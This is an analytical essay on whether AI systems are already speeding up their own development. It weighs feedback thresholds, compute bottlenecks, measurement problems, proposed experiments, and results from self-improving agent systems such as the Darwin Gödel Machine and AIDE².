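Other assumptions would put the feedback above the threshold. The 9% is an average over the whole period, and the later points probably helped researchers more than the earlier ones. If the fourfold gain had come entirely from the last eight points, the recent figure would be 19% per point. The return to research is also uncertain. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list puts efficiency growth at tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% average.

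But research inputs may also have grown faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total inputs grew much faster than threefold a year, the return to research was lower and the threshold was higher.

The calibration is therefore too fragile to rule out acceleration, and METR calls it "very loose" and a first draft. The paper considers shortages of data, training compute and experiments, and the possibility that AI will improve only narrow skills. It finds none of the evidence for these limits overwhelming. It also predicts that the feedback will strengthen as models improve, so a loop below the threshold today could cross it later.

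Earlier forecasts also gave acceleration a modest chance. In August 2025, METR asked experts and experienced forecasters whether the growth rate of effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the forecasters gave it 8%.

### Would a shortage of compute stop the loop?

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need compute. According to the bottleneck objection, a million automated researchers would soon be waiting for the same computers. The reply is that better researchers get more from each experiment by choosing more promising ideas, designing more careful tests and learning more from small trials.

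The disagreement is about how well labour can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If *σ* is below 1, the two are complements, and a shortage of one limits the value of the other. If it is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for limited compute. In the table, compute stays fixed while research labour grows. The calculation uses a standard formula that weights the two inputs equally.

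| Research labour multiplied by | Research effort if *σ* = 0.5 | Research effort if *σ* = 1 | Research effort if *σ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 | 2.0 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 10,000 | 2.0 times | 100 times | 2,550 times |

With *σ* at 0.5, a laboratory can at most double its research effort by adding researchers. This would give it a one-time boost, but not a lasting self-improvement loop.

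*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) models growth when AI can fully replace human researchers. More efficient algorithms then let a laboratory run more copies of the AI on the same computers. If labour and compute are substitutes, an explosion is possible as long as ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. If labour and compute are complements, an explosion requires past discoveries to speed up new ones so strongly that growth would explode even with a fixed number of human researchers. Whitfill and Wu consider that condition fairly implausible.

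One study tried to estimate *σ* from the choices of four companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024. If compute and employees are good substitutes, companies should have responded by using far more compute per employee. They did, which led to an estimate of 2.58 for *σ*.

In the second version of their model, Whitfill and Wu measure compute by how many experiments near the size of the best current models a company can afford, because a small experiment may reveal little about a very large model. Frontier models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of compute got cheaper. Companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to compute, as they would if they couldn't replace large experiments with more staff. The resulting estimate of *σ* was −0.10.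 In the model *σ* can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The same spending pattern supports opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers need a certain amount of compute or a certain number of large experiments. Accounting for the size of frontier models changed the estimate, which should not have happened if the simpler version, based only on the amount of compute, were correct.

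But the second version depends heavily on an assumption about missing data. Whitfill and Wu did not have separate figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year. The number of large experiments a company could run is therefore constant by construction. The analysis also holds training compute fixed, so the estimate depends only on how staff numbers moved with relative prices. If the true ratio changed over time, the estimate could be badly wrong. The one-third figure is also in doubt, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

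With just 27 yearly observations, the study can't settle the dispute, but it does identify a skill that would help, which is predicting large-scale results from small experiments. If AI gets better at this than people, a laboratory can run more useful tests on the same computers. Otherwise, it will still need large experiments.

A related objection is that some algorithms are useful only in large training runs. If capabilities depend on such algorithms, automated researchers might discover methods that their laboratory lacks the compute to use. Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have found mainly large-scale methods because growing compute gave them reason to look for them. If compute were fixed, they might look for methods that make better use of small runs. We can't tell from history how productive that search would be, since the leading laboratories have never had to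 rely on it.

### Lambert's case for lossy improvement

Lambert accepts that AI already speeds up AI research but expects friction to keep the loop from accelerating. He names three assumptions behind recursive self-improvement: models keep improving themselves, each new model brings a bigger improvement than the last, and the process doesn't lose efficiency as it continues. He thinks all three will break down and calls the result "lossy self-improvement".

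One friction is that agents work best on a single measurable target, such as a lower prediction error, while developers have to balance many. A model with a lower error is not always more useful. Lambert estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1–3% of performance, which developers must gain without damaging other abilities. He also expects more repetition and waste as a laboratory adds agents and compute.

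His other argument is the "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. This is the same idea as Bostrom's rising recalcitrance. It explains why *p* could be well below 1, but doesn't estimate how far below. Allen's evidence was that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900, which is a poor guide to how automated researchers would perform.

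Lambert predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight, but whether it does depends on the scale used to measure it. A steady gain of one point a month on Epoch AI's index is linear, but Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of that index, so the same progress is exponential growth in their model. METR's time horizons were still growing exponentially eight months after Lambert wrote, which counts against linear progress in time horizons, though ordinary scaling could explain that growth.

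### Feedback through the wider economy

A shortage of compute is less of an obstacle if AI also helps increase the supply. Better models earn more revenue, which developers can spend on more chips, and AI can help engineers improve chip design. Both routes are slower than rewriting software, but they provide compute that a software-only loop may lack.

Davidson and colleagues model such connections across the whole economy, an approach closer to Hanson's networks of tools than to Yudkowsky's single system. In their model, growth becomes explosive when a dollar spent on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output. If AI automates the same share of tasks in every sector, this happens once that share reaches 13%. Automating 8% would double the economy's long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research has about ten times the effect of automating one in the production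 of final goods, because returns to hardware research have diminished more slowly.

These low thresholds assume that enough automated work can always make up for slow progress on human tasks, because Davidson and colleagues combine the two with a formula that corresponds to the *σ* = 1 column above. If the tasks are complements instead, each additional AI worker adds less than the last, and growth gradually slows. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important.

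They also give an illustrative case, without bottlenecks, in which full automation of software research and a small amount of automation elsewhere make output infinite within six years. Even without bottlenecks, an economy just past the threshold could take many decades to get there, for the same reason that a *p* slightly above 1 produces a slow start. With bottlenecks, explosive growth remains possible only if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough to offset the slowdown caused by the tasks people still do.

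## How can a loop be told apart from more compute and data?

A feedback loop and a growing budget can produce the same record of progress. Economists call this an identification problem. The data fit both explanations equally well, and more data of the same kind won't separate them. It would help to see what happens when only one of the two causes changes.

### One curve from two causes

Take again the two invented laboratories whose records were identical. The scaling laboratory keeps adding compute, while the feedback laboratory keeps its inputs fixed and relies on its models to make its staff more productive. Let *C* be the capability of a laboratory's newest model, and suppose that it rises at the rate

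d*C*/d*t* = *X* × *M*

where *X* stands for the outside inputs (compute, data and human research) and *M* is the factor by which AI multiplies what those inputs achieve. In the scaling laboratory, *M* stays at 1 and the inputs grow as *X* = *gC*₀e^(*gt*). In the feedback laboratory, *X* stays at *g* and *M* = *C* in suitable units. Both give

*C* = *C*₀e^(*gt*)

Now suppose that at time *T* both laboratories freeze AI's contribution. Their researchers keep the AI tools they have but get no newer ones. The scaling laboratory carries on as before. In the feedback laboratory, *M* stays at its value on the day of the freeze, *C*ₜ, and the exponential becomes a straight line:

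*C* = *C*ₜ[1 + *g*(*t* − *T*)]

| Time since the freeze | Capability, scaling laboratory | Capability, feedback laboratory | Feedback laboratory's speed relative to the scaling laboratory's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 doubling time | 2 | 1.7 | 50% |
| 2 doubling times | 4 | 2.4 | 25% |
| 3 doubling times | 8 | 3.1 | 12.5% |

If capability had been doubling every three months, the two laboratories' models would differ by only 15% three months after the freeze, even though one laboratory would already be progressing half as fast as the other. In a short experiment, researchers should therefore measure the speed of progress as well as the level of capability, although speed is harder to measure precisely.

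Freezing AI's contribution is different from taking AI away. If an assistant always doubled researchers' output, however capable it became, taking it away would halve the speed of progress, but freezing its contribution would change nothing, because its help was never growing. A loop requires newer AI to help more than older AI did. METR considers this link, from more capable models to faster algorithmic progress, the most uncertain part of the question.

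A freeze would probably slow progress at a real laboratory without stopping it, and the size of the slowdown would show how much the loop had been contributing.

### How fast the outside inputs are growing

Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Spending on compute is growing at a similar pace, fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Each dollar spent on AI chips also buys about 49% more performance every year, so computing power can grow faster than spending.

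Data is harder to track than compute, and it has no reliable growth rate because Cunningham and colleagues found almost no estimates of what laboratories spend on it. Yet data may matter a great deal here. Developers now train models in reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic grading, and ByteDance's test tasks have much the same form. A model that had practised on thousands of such tasks would probably gain more points in two hours, even if no AI system had helped to develop it.

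In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho thinks that better data may account for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress. He notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including on these environments. One of his examples is DistilBERT, a small model trained on the outputs of a larger one, BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took only 3% as much compute to train. The gain in efficiency looks huge if you count DistilBERT's compute and leave out BERT's.

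Training on another model's outputs also makes scaling harder to tell apart from feedback, since an existing model helps make a new one. But this mostly helps a cheaper model catch up with a stronger one. A loop at the frontier needs models that help produce models better than themselves.

Running agents faster can also raise measured learning speed, because *EdgeBench* gave each agent two hours of clock time. According to Epoch AI, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute could support about 1.8 times as much agent work. Even if that whole gain went into making individual agents faster, and learning speed rose in proportion, it would account for only 0.8 of the four doublings a year that ByteDance reported. A company can also speed up an agent by giving it more hardware, but running agents faster is unlikely to explain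 the trend by itself.

Longer context windows let agents remember more of their work. The longest windows grew about 30-fold a year between mid-2023 and mid-2025, according to Epoch AI, and models' ability to use long inputs improved even faster. In *EdgeBench*'s 12-hour runs, Claude Opus 4.8 usually had a window of 1 million tokens, while the harness shortened the GPT models' histories once they reached 256,000 tokens and the other two models' histories at 200,000. In ByteDance's own comparison, agents with a fivefold larger window scored 5.8 points higher after two hours. Longer windows improve how agents learn, but engineers can supply them without the agents' help.

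The number of people has grown as well. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. That total includes salespeople and managers, so the number of researchers may have grown at a different rate.

### A three-month doubling without a loop

In growth accounting, effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so its yearly growth factor is the product of their yearly growth factors. If effective compute grows by a factor *G* each year, it doubles every 12/log₂ *G* months.

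Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year, and human researchers triple algorithmic efficiency each year without help from AI. Effective compute then grows 12-fold a year and doubles every 3.3 months. If more investment raises compute growth to sixfold a year, effective compute grows 18-fold a year and doubles every 2.9 months, so progress speeds up without a self-improvement loop.

Both rates of compute growth are realistic, since Epoch AI's 90% interval is fourfold to sixfold a year. The rate of algorithmic progress is much less certain. Ho's best guess is that efficiency grows tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold.

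| Growth of training compute per year | Growth of algorithmic efficiency per year | Growth of effective compute per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 12-fold | 3.3 months |
| 5-fold | 3-fold | 15-fold | 3.1 months |
| 6-fold | 3-fold | 18-fold | 2.9 months |
| 5-fold | 2-fold | 10-fold | 3.6 months |
| 5-fold | 10-fold | 50-fold | 2.1 months |
| 5-fold | 50-fold | 250-fold | 1.5 months |

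ByteDance's three-month doubling time falls well within this range. But the match proves little, because learning speed may not be proportional to effective compute. If learning speed grew only with the square root of effective compute, effective compute would have to double every month and a half for learning speed to double in three months. The example shows only that outside inputs can plausibly produce a doubling of this length.

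### Algorithmic progress is a leftover

Nobody observes algorithmic efficiency directly across the whole industry, so researchers usually estimate it as the growth in capability that growing compute doesn't explain. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with how economists estimate productivity, as the economic growth left over after counting labour and capital. The remainder includes the effects of anything left uncounted, such as better data, the compute used to train a teacher model, and help from AI. A loop would make the remainder grow faster, but so would human researchers making more progress than usual.

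Published estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes three sources that estimate efficiency grows roughly three- to fourfold a year. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60x per year* concerns the fall in compute needed to match what the best models could already do. Its discussion includes arguments that 60-fold is too high and threefold is too low. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measured more directly how much capability rose over time for a fixed amount of training compute. Its estimates ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 capability units a year, depending on which models it compared.

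A loop is hard to tell apart from more compute partly because an algorithm's benefit can depend on the amount of compute. Ho describes an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10¹⁵ computing operations and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶. A laboratory can therefore record years of apparent algorithmic progress by running an old algorithm with more and more compute.

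Ho is cautious about this comparison because the experiments were small and the researchers extrapolated across five orders of magnitude to reach the size of modern training runs.

### Selection bias in released models

Laboratories decide how much compute and data to use partly on the basis of how good their algorithms are. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how this can distort estimates that rely on released models. His simplified model is

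ln *L* = ln *B* − *β* ln *D* − *β*ᵧ*Y* − *βε*

Here *L* is the model's prediction error, *B* is a constant, *D* is the amount of training data and *Y* is the number of years since the start of the records. The number *β* measures how much extra data helps, and *β*ᵧ measures how much the error falls each year for a fixed amount of data. Outsiders can't see *ε*, which is how much better a laboratory's algorithms are than the average for that year. The rate of algorithmic progress is *β*ᵧ/*β*, the yearly growth in data that would have brought the same improvement.

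If a laboratory with excellent algorithms trains on 1 trillion tokens and a weaker competitor needs 4 trillion to reach the same error, a statistician who can't see the difference in algorithms will conclude that quadrupling the data achieves nothing. The estimate of *β* will be too low, and dividing by it will make algorithmic progress look too fast. If the laboratories with the best algorithms also use the most data, the statistician will attribute some of the gains from those algorithms to data. The estimate of *β* will then be too high, and algorithmic progress will look too slow.

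Whitfill considers both a positive and a negative correlation between hidden quality and data plausible. Strong companies may have both good algorithms and good data pipelines, but a company that is already ahead also has less reason to pay for scale. In his simulations, true progress was 45% a year, but the estimate was 16.5% when the correlation was 0.5 and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much he assumed companies differ.

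There is some evidence that the bias inflates estimates. *β* was about 0.37 in experiments that held the algorithm fixed, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of released models. Taken at face value, the gap would mean the study overstated the rate of progress about ninefold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the results could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had attributed the gap to the sizes of the models in their data.

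A ninefold error would substantially change the example above. Tripling every year is a continuous growth rate of 1.10, and dividing that rate by nine gives growth of only 13% a year. With compute growing fourfold a year, effective compute would then double every 5.5 months instead of every 3.3.

Ho admits that the objection is potentially devastating, but he still expects efficiency to grow several-fold a year. He estimates that it grew two- to fivefold a year by comparing GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that used about as much training compute and did far better on a test of general knowledge. That figure also relies on an estimated relation between compute and test scores, so it is open to the same objection.

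A constant bias would matter less when looking for a loop, because a change in the estimate would still reflect a change in progress. But the bias could change over time. If a chip shortage made the laboratories with the best algorithms cut back on training, estimated progress would rise even if nothing else had changed. Whitfill recommends assigning compute or algorithms at random, or finding an event that changes compute without affecting the quality of algorithms. A late delivery of chips might be such an event.

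### Tests on a single system

Six kinds of evidence could help distinguish a loop from ordinary scaling. Three come from experiments on individual AI systems, and the other three concern the research of whole laboratories.

| Evidence | What a loop should produce | What ordinary scaling should produce |
|---|---|---|
| The same weights with and without experience, on fresh tasks | Experienced copies learn faster, and more experience widens the gap | All copies learn at the same rate |
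| Older and newer systems with the same improvement job and budget | Each system helps to build a successor that is better at the job, with outside inputs fixed | Systems get better at the job only when outside inputs grow |
| Several rounds of improvement, scored on held-out tasks | A system that updates its improver pulls ahead of one with a frozen improver | Both gain equally |
| Projects in which AI does more or less of the work | The biggest speedups occur where AI does most, and newer AI increases them | Speedups follow staff and compute |
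| The trend in progress after adjusting for inputs | Progress outpaces its inputs as AI does more of the research | Progress changes pace only when inputs do |
| Forecasts registered in advance | Doubling times lengthen less than the slowdown in inputs implies | Doubling times lengthen as much as the slowdown implies |

The direct test of compounding compares how fast copies of an agent with different amounts of experience improve on new tasks. Testing copies that have done 0, 10 and 100 earlier tasks on 17 new ones, with 12 hours per task and three repetitions, would take about 1,800 agent-hours. Building up the experience might take another 1,200. The total would be less than a tenth of the agent time in ByteDance's study.

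The experienced copies might do better only because their memories contain solutions to similar problems, or because a longer prompt makes them work more carefully. Experimenters can check for the effect of prompt length by giving the inexperienced copies equally long notes from unrelated work. They should also count the time spent acquiring the experience, since an agent gains little if it spends 1,200 hours learning and saves only ten. Even a clear benefit from experience would not explain ByteDance's doubling, because the models in that experiment started every task without memories.

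*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines a loop between systems as a sequence in which each system helps build a new one that is better at the same job of improvement. The new system must either need less work for a similar gain or gain more from the same resources and information. Fixing the budget matters because more contributors working in parallel can speed up progress in calendar time even while each improvement takes more work.

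An easy version of the test gives the job to models already on the market. For example, each model could get $1,000 to make the same small training program run faster. But if newer models do better, that may be because their developers used more compute to train them. The result would show that better models are better researchers, which is one part of a loop, but not that earlier models helped to improve later ones. A negative result would tell us more, because a loop that depends on this job requires newer models to be better at it.

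The full version of the test builds a series of systems, each with help from the one before, while outside inputs stay fixed. This is affordable if the systems change only their harnesses or train small models. If every generation needs a frontier training run, only a few companies could attempt it. All the systems should start from the same program, since otherwise the later ones have to find improvements that the earlier ones missed. The task should be new, because a newer model's training data may describe the known solutions.

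*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) points out that repeated optimisation does not by itself establish a loop. The survey compares studies by whether they use independent tests, control resources, check that gains transfer and continue for several rounds. A test for a loop should run for several rounds on held-out tasks and compare the system with an otherwise identical one whose improver stays frozen. Running both systems for five rounds, five times each, would require 50 rounds of improvement.

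Small gains are easy to confuse with noise. If a system succeeds on about half of 100 pass-or-fail tasks, its score has a typical random error of 5 percentage points, which could hide several rounds of real progress. Researchers can also spoil held-out tasks by checking them after every round and stopping at the best score. A final set of tasks that nobody uses until the experiment ends would prevent this.

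### Tests on a whole laboratory

A laboratory could run the freeze described at the start of this section by letting some research teams use its newest model and keeping others on the previous one. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7 on Epoch AI's index, so the newer model would have to raise research productivity by 15% to meet the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated.

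The trial would have to be large. If the output of different teams typically varies by 50% for reasons unrelated to the model, an 80% chance of detecting a 15% difference would require about 175 teams on each model. Having every team alternate between the two models would reduce that number, because each team would serve as its own comparison. A wider gap between the models would also reduce it.

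Such a trial could also give the wrong answer. If teams with the newer model share their discoveries, the other teams speed up too and the measured difference is too small. The difference is too large if teams with the newer model use up the shared compute and slow the others down. The trial would also measure only how much AI helps research, and the resulting improvements would still have to reach the next model. Burtsev assumes a half-year delay for that step in his simulations. With that delay, a three-month trial would be too short to cover the whole cycle.

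Cunningham and colleagues suggest related experiments that randomly assign teams different amounts of staff and compute. They expect these to be expensive and suggest cheaper alternatives, either using AI in place of human researchers or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. Managers' guesses may be badly wrong.

Laboratories could instead compare existing projects in which AI does different amounts of the work, which would require accurate records but no experiment. But staff give AI the tasks whose results are quick to check, and those tasks may have progressed faster even without AI. Comparing each project's speed before and after it adopted AI would be better than comparing finished projects, although a project may also get more compute when it adopts AI.

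If AI has begun to speed up research, progress should outpace what compute, data and staff would predict. Recent history shows how easily this test can go wrong. Epoch AI's index of leading models has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Growth in the computing power of newly sold chips slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Faster progress despite slower growth in computing power might look like strong evidence of a loop.

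But reasoning models were a new training method, and one successful method can raise the pace of progress without any feedback. World chip sales are also the wrong input. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the industry's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates computing power for five leading developers, divided into research, training and inference (running finished models). These estimates should allow better adjustments for compute, but they don't cover data.

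Deciding which inputs come from outside the loop is harder. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. Cunningham and colleagues measure the growth of research effort by averaging the growth of each input, weighted by its share of spending. If agents account for 1% of spending, monthly doubling adds about 9% a year to research effort. If they account for 10%, it multiplies research effort by about 2.3 a year. The actual share is not public.

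Analysts who subtract the agents' work as an ordinary input also remove the feedback that the test is supposed to find. But if they don't count it as an input, any progress it produces will look like a bonus from better AI, even if the laboratory merely paid for many more agents. They should do the calculation both ways. Chips bought with AI revenue raise the same problem, because they are part of a loop through the wider economy but not of one that runs through software alone. Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investment still pays for most of the laboratories' spending, though investors provide it because they expect AI to improve.

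The test could also miss a real loop, especially one that runs between laboratories. Burtsev divides how much an improvement speeds up later research by how much harder that research has become. A ratio above 1 means that improvements amplify one another. Suppose that two laboratories each have a ratio of 0.7 from their own improvements and gain another 0.4 from the other's. Together they reach 1.1, but an experiment inside one laboratory would detect only feedback too weak to sustain itself.

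A slowdown in compute would provide a natural experiment for testing forecasts registered in advance. Training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, according to Epoch AI, and runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. On current trends, runs will reach that length around 2027. If developers don't make up the difference with more chips, compute growth would then fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling each year, effective compute would double every 3.5 months instead of every 3.1, a difference that might not show up on a noisy benchmark.

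A sharper slowdown in compute growth would be more informative. If training compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, ordinary scaling with the same algorithmic progress would give a doubling time of 4.1 months. A loop strong enough to raise algorithmic growth from threefold to sixfold a year would keep the doubling time at 3.1 months. Supporters of each explanation could publish such predictions now for several possible rates of compute growth, so that the test would not depend on guessing budgets correctly.

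Registering forecasts takes little effort, but the results can take a year or more to arrive, and the evaluators need to keep their tasks and settings unchanged. The forecasts also have to give specific numbers. Otherwise, believers in a loop could explain any outcome by choosing the loop's strength after seeing the results, and believers in scaling could do the same by crediting every surprise to unmeasured data. Even with specific numbers, a correct forecast of 3.1 months would not prove that AI caused the extra algorithmic progress, since human researchers could have had an unusually good year. That explanation would be less likely if a randomised trial in the same period found that teams with newer models made faster progress.

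## Have experiments shown a system getting better at improving itself?

Several experiments have shown a system raising its own scores, and a few have shown a system getting better at making improvements. None has shown that this makes progress speed up from round to round.

The clearest test of whether a system has become better at improving itself is to give the old and new versions the same improvement job and the same budget, then use held-out tasks to compare what they produce. Few experiments meet all of these conditions. A higher task score alone doesn't show that a system's ability to make improvements has increased.

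### An early improver that rewrote itself

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) directly measured how well an improver worked. The improver was a short program that took another program and a way of scoring it, prompted a language model for better versions, and returned the one with the highest score. Since the improver was also a program, they could run it on its own code. They judged each version of the improver by the performance of the programs it produced.

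Those programs had to solve a puzzle in which a hidden rule labels ten-bit strings and some of the labels are wrong. With GPT-4, the improver's average result on fresh puzzles rose over the first few rounds of self-improvement, but it fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. One of the rewritten improvers also beat the original on five new kinds of problem, by 1.5 to 54 percentage points.

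This was evidence of a better improver, but only on small puzzles. Zelikman and colleagues also point out that an improver can get better at such tasks without getting better at improving itself. They don't call the method full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changed.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own code

Later systems rewrite a whole agent. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that changes its own code only when it can prove that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. Their system starts with a simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files, and then repeats five steps:

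1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few working offspring, but weaker agents also have a chance.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes that improvement into a copy of its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tries the new agent on 10 coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
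5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. It doesn't have to beat its parent, because a change that looks poor now may lead to a good one later.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20.0% for the original. The underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same throughout. The changes to the agent included a tool that edits part of a file instead of overwriting all of it, and a routine that makes several attempts at a task and chooses the best.

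Zhang and colleagues tested whether agents that were better at making improvements had contributed. They ran a version in which the original agent made every change, even to agents that had surpassed it. Two other versions used simpler search methods. Polyglot, a second benchmark, has tasks in several programming languages.

| Version | Best agent on SWE-bench Verified | Best agent on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
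| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always builds on the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version with a fixed improver still gained 19 points on SWE-bench Verified, so most of the progress did not depend on the improver getting better. Updating the improver added another 11 points. It also raised the share of generated agents that could still edit code from 32.5% to 51.3%.

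The comparison has weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues compared the versions by number of rounds, not by cost, even though an agent that makes several attempts at each task costs more to run. They report repeat runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7%. The search method also matters, since choosing parents too narrowly lowered scores about as much as freezing the improver.

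Some of the measured gain came from fitting the tasks that guided the search. The success rate rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the run, but from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, a gain about a third smaller. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench Verified had clearly become better at programming, because in a more independent test it solved 28.9% of Polyglot, twice as much as the original agent.

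Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that programs better is also better at improving itself, since improving the agent means editing code, but this may not hold. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, whose developers found that an agent's benchmark score can differ from its potential for further improvement. Their system rates an agent by how well its descendants perform.

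### Letting the system rewrite its improver

Outside programming, the assumption is even weaker. Learning to write better poetry, for instance, doesn't make an agent better at editing its own code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines the part that does the task and the part that makes improvements into one program that can rewrite both. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people had fixed the procedure for proposing improvements.

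The new system first improved itself at reviewing research papers and designing rewards for robots. The researchers then gave it an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems, and it was effective at producing better graders. When they transferred the two parts separately, the improver accounted for nearly all the benefit. It had acquired general methods, such as keeping a memory of earlier attempts and tracking their results.

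This is the most direct evidence that a system can become a better improver, because skill at the original tasks can't explain the benefit in a new subject. But Zhang and colleagues say in the hyperagents paper their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. The language models stayed frozen, and people chose the tasks and the evaluation.

MetaRSI gave a similar result: its rewritten improver beat the original, but the gains still shrank from round to round.

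### AIDE²: eight days against two years

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a self-improvement loop on AI research. They work at Weco, a company that builds research agents. In their system, AIDE², an outer agent rewrites an inner one. The inner agent receives code and a measurable goal, such as a more accurate model, and tries edits until it has spent a fixed dollar budget. The outer agent changes the inner agent's search method, memory or instructions, and the system keeps the new version if it does better.

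The experiment had strong controls. Every version of the inner agent had the same budget for each task, which also covered running its experiments, so no version could win by spending more. The inner agent saw only a public score while it worked, but the system chose between versions using a private score from data the agent never saw. The private score mattered because about a quarter of the versions that failed on it had beaten the current best version on the public score.

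Over eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system accepted seven. The private score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for a research agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues then tested three versions from the main run on four benchmarks that had not been used to choose them.

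| Held-out benchmark | Starting version | Version 47 | Version 85 (final) | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench: programming contests (contest performance) | 1536 | 1713 | 1790 | 1511 |
| MLE-Bench: machine-learning competitions (percentile, from 0 to 1) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench: machine-learning research code (improvement) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2: weather forecasting (gain in skill) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

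The final version matched or beat the human-built agent on all four benchmarks, which is the basis for the claim that eight days of automated work outdid two years of human work. Its lead is clear in the programming contests. In weather forecasting it is large but uncertain, because the human-built agent's three runs varied widely. On the two machine-learning benchmarks, the differences are no larger than random error. Even the starting version did about as well as the human-built agent in the programming contests, so that benchmark may not reflect what Weco's staff spent two years on.

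The two years of human work also contributed to the eight-day result, because the outer agent was the human-built agent. It ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a more capable model than the Gemini 3 Flash inside the inner agents, and none of the versions it produced replaced it as the improver. The main run is therefore like the fixed-improver version of the Darwin Gödel Machine. It shows that AI can improve a research agent, but it doesn't test whether the improver gets better.

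Progress also slowed during the run. Five of the seven accepted rewrites came from the first 47 proposals and two from the remaining 52. The contest score rose by 177 points over the first 47 proposals and by 77 over the next 38, about half the gain per proposal. The other three benchmarks showed no clear gain after version 47.

The slowdown makes sense because the rewrites greatly shortened the agent's prompts, and an agent can make a cut like that only once. The starting version always refined its best solution so far and put its entire history into every prompt, which overflowed the context window in some runs. The final version switches between five strategies and reads a short summary instead, which made its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter by the end of a run.

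Such changes can still be valuable. In the contests, Gemini 3 Flash with the final harness outscored Claude Fable 5 with the starting harness, 1858 to 1796, on the same $20 budget. But Srikanth and colleagues can't tell which changes caused the gains. One change repaired a scoring script that marked every test case as failed whenever one failed. The repair was legitimate, but it may have raised the private score without making the agent better at research.

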